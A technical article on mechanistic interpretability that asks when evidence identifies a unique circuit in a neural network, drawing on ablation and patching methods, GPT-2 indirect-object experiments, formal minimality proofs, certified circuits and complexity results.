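# When the evidence singles out one circuit in a neural network, and when rival circuits remain

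## What a circuit explanation claims, and what would make it the only one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the source of one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Papers often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if the network had only one. Whether there is only one matters in practice, because disabling a circuit does little to stop a behaviour that other components can also produce.

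### The network as a graph

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Circuit researchers mostly describe the steps that follow as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running store of numbers, the residual stream, and every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple units called neurons) transform the information at a single position. If x is the content of the stream entering a layer, and h₁, h₂ and so on are that layer's heads, the attention step replaces x with x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …, and the MLP layer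 then adds its own output in the same way. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Since every output goes into the same stream, any component can read what any earlier one wrote. The components therefore form a graph, with an edge from each one to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a common test subject, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers, which makes 156 components. These have 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Nobody can test them all, so a circuit found in a model like this comes from a search that tested a tiny fraction of the candidates.

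### One prompt and several ways to interfere with it

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and generated sentences from 15 templates with varying names, places and things. Their main score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

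Researchers interfere with components to learn which ones matter. An ablation replaces a component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs, with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of sentences, and resample ablation uses its value on one other input. These methods remove different information. Suppose a head always signals that a name comes next and, in this sentence, also signals that the name is "Mary". Zero ablation removes both signals. Mean ablation over similar sentences with other names removes the "Mary" signal but keeps the general one, because it is the same in all of them.

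Resample ablation is also called activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure step by step in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs from the original in a single respect. For the store sentence, this could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to "John". The experimenter runs the network on this altered prompt and saves its activations, then runs the original prompt, replaces one head's output with the saved value and measures how far the answer moves from "Mary" towards "John". If it moves a lot, the original behaviour needed that head's output. Patching in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, tests whether the head's output is enough to bring "Mary" back.

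A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two heads both feed a later head. If the later head needs both inputs, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring either one alone does not bring it back. If the later head needs only one of them, spoiling either does no harm, and a researcher who spoils heads one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring a single late component can also bring back the whole answer, because that component has already received the results of the earlier ones, but it could not compute "Mary" from the sentence on its own.

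To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. F(M) is the full network's average score, and F(C) is the average score when only circuit C is intact. The fraction F(C)/F(M) is one common measure of faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behavior. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the store sentences reaches 87%.

A faithful circuit is sufficient in this sense, but it need not be necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imagined network with two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone. A faithful circuit is minimal if it contains no smaller faithful circuit. Assuming neither C₁ nor C₂ contains a spare part, both are minimal, and faithfulness gives no basis for choosing between them. Wang and colleagues preferred a further standard, completeness, which requires the circuit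 and the network to keep agreeing when the experimenter removes the same components from both. C₁ alone fails because removing C₁ from both leaves an empty circuit, while the network still answers correctly using C₂. C₁ and C₂ together pass. Whether the network has a unique circuit therefore depends on the standard, since it has two minimal faithful circuits but only one complete account.

### Where the computation happens, and what it is

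Faithfulness concerns only the circuit's location. Most circuit explanations also claim that the circuit runs a particular algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) separates these claims by defining an explanation as a pair. The first part is a subgraph of the network, which is the "where". The second is a mapping that translates the subgraph's activations into the values of an algorithm's variables, which supplies the "what". The mapping must be consistent, meaning that running a step in the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm's step.

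For the store sentence, Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that collects the names, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one, "Mary". An algorithm that finds the subject of the last clause and outputs the other name would give the same answer.

A researcher could be sure of a circuit's location and still not know its algorithm. Suppose the evidence shows that certain heads stop later heads from attending to "John". They might pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared, and the list of heads would be the same either way. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities with inputs on which the two signals conflicted, and found that the heads used both but relied more on position. The network with the duplicate circuits C₁ and C₂ is the reverse case, since we know the algorithm but not which circuit runs it. Méloux and colleagues found both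 kinds of ambiguity in tiny networks, along with many circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly.

### Four things to settle beforehand

A researcher can't determine whether a circuit is the only one until they have fixed the behaviour and its inputs, the candidate components, the ablation and the tolerance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the published circuit for the store sentences using several reasonable-looking methods. The original method gave a score of 87%, but others gave scores above 100% or below zero.

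**The behaviour and its inputs.** What counts as "completes the sentence with Mary" depends on how it is scored. A score based on the probability of "Mary" among all words includes whatever makes the network expect a name at all, but a score that compares only "Mary" with "John" leaves that out. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, presumably because it used a stricter measure or other sentences.

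The choice of test sentences can also determine whether two algorithms can be told apart. Dropping the repeated name and avoiding the last subject always give the same answer on the ordinary templates. They differ if an extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", comes between the trip to the store and John's giving, so that both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of such inputs, against 0.7% of ordinary ones. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, so the added length did not cause the rise. Repetition evidently affects the network's answer, but the network still gets most of these sentences right, which an algorithm that simply discarded every repeated name could not do because it would have no name left to output. An explanation that has no rival on the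 15 templates may gain one, or fail outright, when the set of sentences grows.

With patching, the inputs also include the altered prompt. If we replace Mary and John with Alice and Bob throughout, patching will find components that carry the names. It will probably miss a head that only signals "the second name came up again", because that head does the same thing in both runs. If we change only the second "John" to "Alice", no name repeats, and patching finds the head.

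The same network can have one minimal circuit or several, depending on whether the candidate components are heads or edges. Suppose head A detects the repeated name and head C outputs the answer. A's signal can reach C directly or through head B, and either route is enough. If the candidates are whole heads, the only minimal circuit is A and C, because B is dispensable. If the candidates are edges, there are two minimal circuits, one for each route, and neither contains the other.

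Any component that the search does not consider stays active, so a circuit can depend on it without listing it. Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads. Their early checks found that knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little damage, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Their circuit therefore depends on MLP layers that it does not include, and a search that also had to choose among MLP layers might well find several circuits. The results also depend on whether the search selects whole components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole components recur across examples within a task but look much alike across unrelated tasks, while circuits built from neurons show the opposite pattern.

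Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation for the store sentence depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A researcher who wants to include the components that make the model predict a name should ablate with zeros. One who wants only the components that make it predict Mary rather than John should ablate with averages. These are different tasks, so there's no reason to expect the same circuit.

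Zeroing neurons and resampling their values can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the neurons belong in a circuit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons, the usual control, had almost no effect. But resampling the 12 chosen neurons, by giving them the values they had taken on other capital questions, changed almost nothing. Their activations barely varied from question to question (a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53). The model relied on a near-constant signal from them, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

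Nobody expects a circuit to match the full network's score exactly, so researchers have to choose a tolerance, the largest shortfall at which a circuit still counts as faithful. The published circuit reaches 87% of the network's score, so it passes with a 15% tolerance and fails with a 10% one. A looser tolerance admits more circuits and can create rivals. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, and the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. With a 10% tolerance, the network without those heads still counts as faithful, so it must contain a minimal faithful circuit that uses none of them. Any minimal circuit that does use one of them therefore has a rival. With a 3% tolerance, the network without those heads is no longer faithful, so this argument can't settle whether a rival exists.

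It also matters whether the tolerance applies to the average or to each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit matched the network's score on average but was far above or below it on many individual sentences. A limit on the average is much easier to meet than the same limit on every sentence, so more rival circuits probably meet it.

### Identifiability, and three situations that look alike

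Statisticians have long studied the underlying problem under the name identifiability. Each setting of a statistical model's unknown parameters implies a certain distribution of data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) states the usual definition, that a parameter is identifiable if no two of its values imply the same distribution. If the data depend on a and b only through the sum a + b, then (2, 3) and (1, 4) imply the same distribution, and no amount of data can distinguish them, although the sum itself is still identifiable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks. All the explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and the evidence can identify the class without identifying a single member. On this account, finding that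 an ablation changes the output establishes an effect of that ablation but does not yet locate the mechanism uniquely. Neural networks differ from the statistical case in that their weights and activations can all be inspected, whereas a statistician's parameters are hidden. The full computation is therefore available, but a researcher's shorter account of it may not be the only one that fits the evidence.

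Now suppose that two searches on the store sentences return different lists of edges. There are three quite different things this could mean.

The network may contain two mechanisms, such as one group of heads that drops the repeated name and another that finds the last subject. Each could complete the ordinary sentences alone. They would behave differently when both names occur twice, and the network's mistakes would depend on which mechanism was disabled.

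Two explanations may also describe the same mechanism. A list of heads and a list of the neurons active alongside them can both be right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time, as finite-state automata, machines that step between a fixed set of states. Such a description needn't conflict with a circuit diagram of the same network. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or different places in the network.

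Circuits described at the same level but with different edges are harder to judge. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia language models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and the tests found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. In the terms used above, these can be rival circuits because they are different subgraphs that do the same job, but they need not be different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or inside a component, so they could have missed a finer distinction.

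Finally, the search itself may be at fault. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) distinguishes identifiability, which requires a unique answer, from estimability, which also requires the answer to be stable when the data change slightly. Similarly, a network might have a single minimal circuit that a search keeps missing because it scores edges on too few sentences or approximates their effects too roughly. Testing each returned circuit against the fixed standard can show whether this is the case. If several are faithful and minimal, the network has rival circuits; if only one is, the search is unreliable. Makou and colleagues also got different edges from repeated runs on the same kind of words, and they suspect that the search was drawing from a pool of interchangeable circuits. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a circuit is unique, because a search that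 always prunes edges in the same order can return the same one of two duplicate circuits every time.

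## What can be proved about uniqueness

Repeated searches can agree and still miss a rival circuit, but a proof could rule rivals out. Once a researcher has fixed the behaviour, the candidate components, the ablation and the tolerance, every subset of the components is either faithful or not. Testing every subset would show how many minimal circuits there are, but GPT-2 small has 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. Under some standards of faithfulness, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One check per component, plus one more, is then enough to determine whether there is only one minimal circuit.

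### Four senses of "minimal"

So far "minimal" has meant that a faithful circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this subset-minimality and distinguish it from three other senses. They illustrate all four with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

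The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs when every component outside it is set to zero. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 are faithful.

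| Sense | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | How many qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component whose removal breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

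The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why local minimality is weak. Removing v₂ alone makes the output wrong, because nothing cancels v₃, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which gives the correct output. Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not minimal in any stricter sense. By their own definition it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five makes the output wrong.

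A claim that a circuit is the only minimal one is hard to interpret unless it specifies the sense of "minimal". This network has a single smallest circuit, {v₁}, but four others are also subset-minimal, each pairing v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Preferring {v₁} because it is shortest is reasonable if the aim is a short description, but its size isn't evidence that the network relies on v₁ rather than on v₂ and v₄. The intact network runs all of these circuits, and the surplus cancels. Here "minimal" will still mean subset-minimal, because a larger circuit can be minimal in that sense even when the network contains a smaller one elsewhere.

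Many searches don't meet even that standard. A common greedy method starts with the whole network, goes through the components in some order and discards each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. Here, whatever the order, it discards only v₆ and stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, because removing any other single component gives the wrong output. A researcher who ran it in a hundred different orders would get the same circuit every time, even though that circuit contains seven smaller faithful ones.

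### When adding components does no harm

A standard of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The standard in the toy network is not monotonic. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not, because v₂ adds an x₁ that nothing cancels. Standards for language models can also be non-monotonic. If some heads make the right answer less likely, a circuit may match the network's score without them, and adding one back can move the score outside the tolerance.

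Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a monotonic standard, a single pass of the greedy method returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the method keeps a component c because the current circuit fails without it. Every later circuit is a subset of the current one, so if a later circuit were faithful without c, the current one would have been too. Every component the method keeps is therefore still needed at the end.

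They also describe a kind of standard that is guaranteed to be monotonic under two conditions. The standard requires the circuit to match the network, to within the tolerance, on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. The circuit must do so whatever values the components outside it take, provided some input in a second region, the patching domain, could produce those values. The two conditions are that the patching domain contains the input region and that its activations are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input in the domain gives some components certain values, and another gives other components certain values, then a single input in the domain can give all of them those values together.

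Suppose that circuit C meets the standard and that we add a component c to it. Before the addition, C matched the network for every permitted value of c, combined with every permitted value of the other components outside C. After the addition, c computes its own value, which is one of those permitted values. C therefore already matched the network in every case that applies to the larger circuit, so the larger circuit also meets the standard.

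The toy network shows that the closure condition is needed. If the outside components all take their values from a single run on some other input, the input region and the patching domain are the same four inputs, so the first condition holds. The circuit {v₁} is still faithful, because v₂ and v₃ agree in any run and cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅. But {v₁, v₂} isn't faithful, because v₂ follows the original input while v₃ follows the other one, so the standard isn't monotonic. The set of activations isn't closed, because no input makes v₂ and v₃ differ.

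If each outside component may instead take any of its own values independently, {v₁} fails too, because v₂ could be 1 while v₃ is 0, which flips the output. The standard is now monotonic, and the only minimal circuit is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. With the same behaviour and components, the network has five minimal circuits if the researcher patches the outside components together, but only one if they are patched separately.

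Closure is hard to satisfy in a network with several layers. The values in one layer determine those in the next, so no input can produce one image's first-layer activations together with another's second-layer activations, unless both images give the same second-layer activations. A researcher can satisfy closure by letting each component outside the circuit vary independently over a fixed range, provided the range covers every value the component could compute while others are patched. The circuit then has to work under combinations of values that the network would never produce, so it may have to be larger.

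### A test for a determined circuit

Under a monotonic standard, a short test shows whether a circuit is determined, meaning that it is the only minimal one. Call a component indispensable if removing it alone from the full network makes the network unfaithful, and let N be the set of all indispensable components. It follows from the definitions alone that there is exactly one minimal circuit if and only if N is faithful.

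The proof starts from the fact that every faithful circuit contains all of N. Suppose a faithful circuit lacked some indispensable component i. That circuit would be part of the network without i, and since adding components to a faithful circuit leaves it faithful, the network without i would also be faithful. This contradicts the assumption that i is indispensable.

If N is faithful, it is the only minimal faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit contains all of N, so no smaller faithful circuit exists inside N, and any other faithful circuit isn't minimal because it contains N.

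For the other direction, suppose there is exactly one minimal circuit, M, and let j be any dispensable component. The network without j is faithful, so it contains a minimal circuit. That circuit must be M, so M does not contain j. Since j could be any dispensable component, M contains only indispensable ones. It also contains all of them, as every faithful circuit does. Therefore M is N, and N is faithful.

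Testing for uniqueness takes one check for each component, to see whether the network stays faithful without it, and one check of N, which makes 157 checks for the 156 components of GPT-2 small. A researcher who already has a minimal circuit needs to check only that circuit's own components, which would take 26 checks for a 26-head circuit like the one for the store sentences. If the network stays faithful without one of them, the remaining components contain a minimal circuit that lacks it, which is a rival. If removing each one on its own makes the network unfaithful, the circuit consists entirely of indispensable components and, under a monotonic standard, has no rival.

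In one example, a behaviour needs component a and either b or c, and all three are active on the inputs being studied. Ablating (switching off) a stops the behaviour, but ablating only b or only c doesn't, so only a is indispensable. Since a alone doesn't produce the behaviour, the test fails, and there are indeed two minimal circuits, {a, b} and {a, c}.

The researcher could instead leave c off the list of candidates. If c is also switched off throughout, a and b are both indispensable, and {a, b} is determined. If c keeps running unlisted, as the MLP layers did in the work of Wang and colleagues, b is dispensable and {a} is determined. In both cases the circuit is unique relative to the list, but that uniqueness comes from the decision about c.

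*Redundancy in Logic II* gives the same result for formulas made up of clauses, where a clause is redundant if the others already imply it. Removing redundant clauses one at a time leaves a subset that has no redundant clauses and is equivalent to the whole formula. There is only one such subset exactly when the clauses that are not redundant in the full formula together imply all the others. In the formula with clauses "x", "y", "if x then y" and "if y then x", each clause follows from the other three, so all four are redundant. The formula has three such subsets: "x" with "y", "x" with "if x then y", and "y" with "if y then x".

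The logical version also relies on monotonicity, since in classical logic an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. *Redundancy in Logic I* gives several definitions of redundancy that are equivalent in classical logic and notes that they differ in non-monotonic logics.

A stronger result holds for a function's inputs. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks which inputs to a fixed system can be removed without losing the information that determines its decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one minimal sufficient set, and it consists of every input that can change the decision while the others stay fixed. If some combinations never occur, there may be several. For example, if a decision depends only on two sensors that always agree, each sensor alone is a minimal sufficient set.

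A classifier can also need more inputs when the range of cases widens. Simas examined one that reads digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but over all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, it took 15. Because the classifier is a decision tree, the larger claim could be checked without running all the combinations.

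Simas's argument also applies to components in a single layer, if the inputs produce every combination of their values and the circuit must match the network exactly. Rival circuits can appear if any of these conditions is missing. In the example with a, b and c, the behaviour covers only inputs on which all three are active, so b and c can substitute for each other. A tolerance above zero can also allow rivals, because the network may stay within the tolerance after losing either of two small contributions but not both.

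### What goes wrong without monotonicity

In the XOR network with outside components set to zero, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network gives the wrong output, so all five are indispensable, and together they are faithful. The test would therefore identify {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as the only minimal circuit. But it isn't minimal, because seven smaller circuits inside it are also faithful. The first step of the proof fails here because {v₂, v₄} is faithful although it lacks v₁.

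Another small network from Hadad and colleagues shows that the test can give the wrong circuit even when there is only one minimal circuit. The network has a single input x and three hidden units. Units p and q both compute ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while unit r passes on x. The output is p − q + r, which equals x. If x ranges from −1 to 1, r alone is the only minimal circuit. But p and q are indispensable by the definition above, since removing either leaves the other uncancelled, so the test would wrongly include them. If x ranges only from 0 to 1, p also equals x, so p alone becomes a rival to r.

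If the network is still faithful without some component of a proposed minimal circuit, a rival circuit exists, whether or not the standard is monotonic. The heads that copy the right name, discussed earlier, are an example. But without monotonicity, removing each component separately can't prove that no rival exists.

### Blocking sets

When several circuits remain, a researcher may want to know how much of the network must be removed to break them all. Hadad and colleagues call a group of components a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Under a monotonic standard, these are exactly the groups whose removal breaks the full network.

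In the example with a, b and c, the minimal blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each. A circuit that missed a blocking set entirely would lie within the part of the network that fails without that set, so it would fail too. Conversely, a circuit that contains a component from every blocking set must be faithful, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set that it missed. Choosing a from the first set and b or c from the second gives the two minimal circuits, {a, b} and {a, c}.

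A hitting set for a collection of sets has at least one member in common with each of them. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and that the smallest hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set. Here {a} hits both {a, b} and {a, c}, so switching off a alone stops the behaviour. Switching off b alone does not, even though b belongs to a minimal circuit.

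Equivalently, a circuit is determined exactly when every minimal blocking set consists of one component. If {b, c} is a blocking set and neither component is indispensable, then there are rival minimal circuits, one without b and another without c. They can't be the same circuit, because no faithful circuit lacks both components. Three checks establish this, one removing b, one removing c, and one removing both.

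The same argument applies to larger groups of components. GPT-2 small can lose any one of its later MLP layers and still handle Wang and colleagues' store sentences, but it cannot lose all of them. This would prove that the behaviour has more than one minimal circuit if MLP layers were among the candidates, the standard were monotonic, and each single loss fell within the tolerance. The usual scores for that task are not guaranteed to be monotonic, so the result makes rival circuits likely but not certain.

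To look for a smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues remove single components, then pairs, then larger groups, and record each group whose removal breaks the network. A solver then finds a smallest hitting set, which contains at least one component from every group recorded so far. Every faithful circuit must also contain a component from each of these groups, so none can be smaller than this hitting set. If the hitting set is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit and the search ends.

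They tried this on 50 handwritten digits and a network with 31 neurons, using only groups of up to three neurons, of which there are 4,991. None of their methods found a circuit smaller than the bound. Some circuits from the greedy method matched it exactly, and some of the hitting sets passed the faithfulness check. Meeting the bound proves that a circuit has the smallest possible size, but another circuit may have the same size, as {a, b} and {a, c} do.

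### Certified circuits in image networks

Most circuit searches test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this approach with a search that removes a component only if it can certify that the remaining circuit is faithful throughout a continuous region of inputs. They attach a copy of the candidate circuit to the full network, so that both receive the same input, and give the pair to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. The search certifies the circuit if these bounds show that the two outputs differ by no more than the tolerance anywhere in the region.

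The tests used four small image networks. One classifies digits (MNIST), one everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates control values for steering an aircraft on the ground. The components were neurons in the digit network. In the other three they were convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. Both searches were greedy and set components outside the circuit to zero. They found one circuit for each batch of three images, using at least 100 batches per network. The verifier then checked whether each sample-based circuit stayed faithful throughout the region around its images.

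| Network | Candidates | Average size, sampled | Stayed faithful, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits stayed faithful because the search made only removals it could certify. They were on average only one to three components larger than the sampled circuits. The certified searches took between three and fifty minutes, while the sampled ones took less than a third of a second on average.

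A second experiment varied the components outside the circuit, rather than the image, over a continuous domain. Circuits found by ordinary zero or mean ablation stayed faithful in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network. Certified circuits were similar in size and again stayed faithful in every case. In the digit network they were slightly smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation.

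These results are strong evidence that sampled circuits are more fragile than their scores suggest. They don't show whether a circuit is unique, because each certificate covers only one circuit. In the example with a, b and c, a greedy search that considers c first returns {a, b}, one that considers b first returns {a, c}, and a verifier would certify either. Hadad and colleagues always searched in a fixed order, from later layers to earlier ones, because the order affects the resulting circuit.

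A verifier could, however, be used to prove uniqueness. A greedy pass over the digit network's 31 neurons makes 31 checks, and the test for a determined circuit would need 32, so under a monotonic standard the proof would take about as much computation as finding one circuit. Verifiers often use approximate bounds, so a component could look indispensable only because the bounds were too loose to certify its removal. A sound proof of uniqueness therefore needs a counterexample for each component claimed to be indispensable (an input, with permitted values for the outside components, on which the network fails without that component). It also needs a certificate for the whole set of indispensable components, after which the remaining components need no check.

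### How hard the general problem is

Without monotonicity, no comparably fast test is known, and there are good reasons to doubt that a general one exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how the difficulty of answering questions about circuits grows with network size. They studied multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as components, removed the neurons outside the circuit and required the circuit to give exactly the network's output. They considered both local questions, which concern known inputs, and global questions, which concern every possible input.

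Finding a faithful circuit below a given size is NP-complete in the local case. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The global case is harder (complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP) because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, unless widely held assumptions about computation are false, fast algorithms can't in general guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

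A related result from Simas shows that even a single check can be hard. Given a compact description of a system with yes-or-no inputs, deciding whether one input can be removed without ever changing a decision is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that the input matters, but no known method can always confirm quickly that it is removable. The test for a determined circuit needs few checks, but each may be a problem of this kind if the domain is large enough.

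Counting the minimal faithful circuits for a known input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. But we can test whether there is only one such circuit without counting them all. Suppose a behaviour needs at least one component from each of 20 separate pairs, which gives 2²⁰ minimal circuits, or more than a million. The test for a determined circuit needs only 41 checks to establish that there is more than one. Forty checks show that no component is indispensable, and one shows that the empty set isn't faithful. Counting is also easy in this example because the pairs are separate, but no fast method is known when pairs share components.

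Two other problems that Adolfi and colleagues study bear directly on rival circuits. One is to find a small set of neurons that includes at least one from every faithful circuit. They call such a set a necessary circuit, and under a monotonic standard it is a blocking set. Someone who wanted to stop a behaviour for good would want to remove it. Finding one below a given size is NP-hard, even when the network is shallow. The name is a little misleading, since no single member has to be necessary. For example, {b, c} qualifies in the earlier example, though neither b nor c is necessary on its own.

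The other question, about robustness, is whether the network's output survives the removal of any group of up to k neurons from a chosen set H. Deciding this for a known input is coNP-complete, but the computation required depends mainly on the size of H, not the size of the network. A researcher could take H to be a proposed circuit and test every group inside it. A set of 26 components has about 67 million subsets. Testing them all takes a great deal of computing for one input sentence, but far less than testing 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. If the output survives the loss of all 26, the network holds a second circuit that shares no component with the first.

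Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find. The method of Adolfi and colleagues puts the components in some order and switches off the first half. If the behaviour survives, it switches off half of the remainder. If not, it restores half of what it removed. It keeps halving until it reaches a circuit that works with a particular component and fails without it. With 156 components this takes eight checks, but the circuit may include any number of parts that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated searches, which remove one component at a time when the effect is small, give useful results partly because they suit this weaker goal. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit gives almost no information about rivals, since all 16 faithful circuits in the XOR network are quasi-minimal.

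Hardness results like these describe the worst case over all possible networks. A particular trained network may have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues leave that possibility open, although they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Their results are for neurons in perceptrons, but transformers contain perceptrons as their MLP layers, so the same difficulty applies to searching for neuron circuits in a language model. Unless the standard is monotonic, a fast search that finds no second circuit is therefore very little evidence that the first is unique.

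Monotonicity removes much of this difficulty, but guaranteeing it can make each check harder. On a fixed list of sentences with a fixed ablation, each check takes little compute, but nothing ensures that the standard is monotonic. A standard that covers every permitted combination of values outside the circuit can be monotonic by construction, but each check then ranges over an enormous or infinite set of cases and needs a verifier. Current verifiers can handle image networks of moderate size, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that still pose major challenges.

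## Tiny networks in which every circuit can be counted

Hardness results describe how the work grows with the size of a network, so they don't rule out brute force on a very small one. A network with ten connections has only 1,024 subsets of connections, which a computer can test in moments. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for this and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria, to see whether there was ever just one.

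### Two strategies and four searches

The networks were multilayer perceptrons, and their tasks were Boolean functions such as XOR, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Boolean tasks suit an exhaustive search because the candidate algorithms, which are sequences of logic gates such as AND and OR, are also easy to list.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the circuit-first strategy, they run each possible subgraph as a separate network and keep those that give the full network's answer on every input. They then search for interpretations of each surviving circuit. An interpretation translates every neuron's activation into 0 or 1 and assigns the neuron a gate consistent with those values on every input.

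The algorithm-first strategy begins with the gate sequences that compute the task. For each of these algorithms, it searches for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues scored each such mapping by interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often swapping a value inside the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. Among the mappings with a perfect score, they counted the minimal ones, which use no surplus neurons.

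A textbook network for XOR illustrates these searches. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. An output above ½ counts as 1.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
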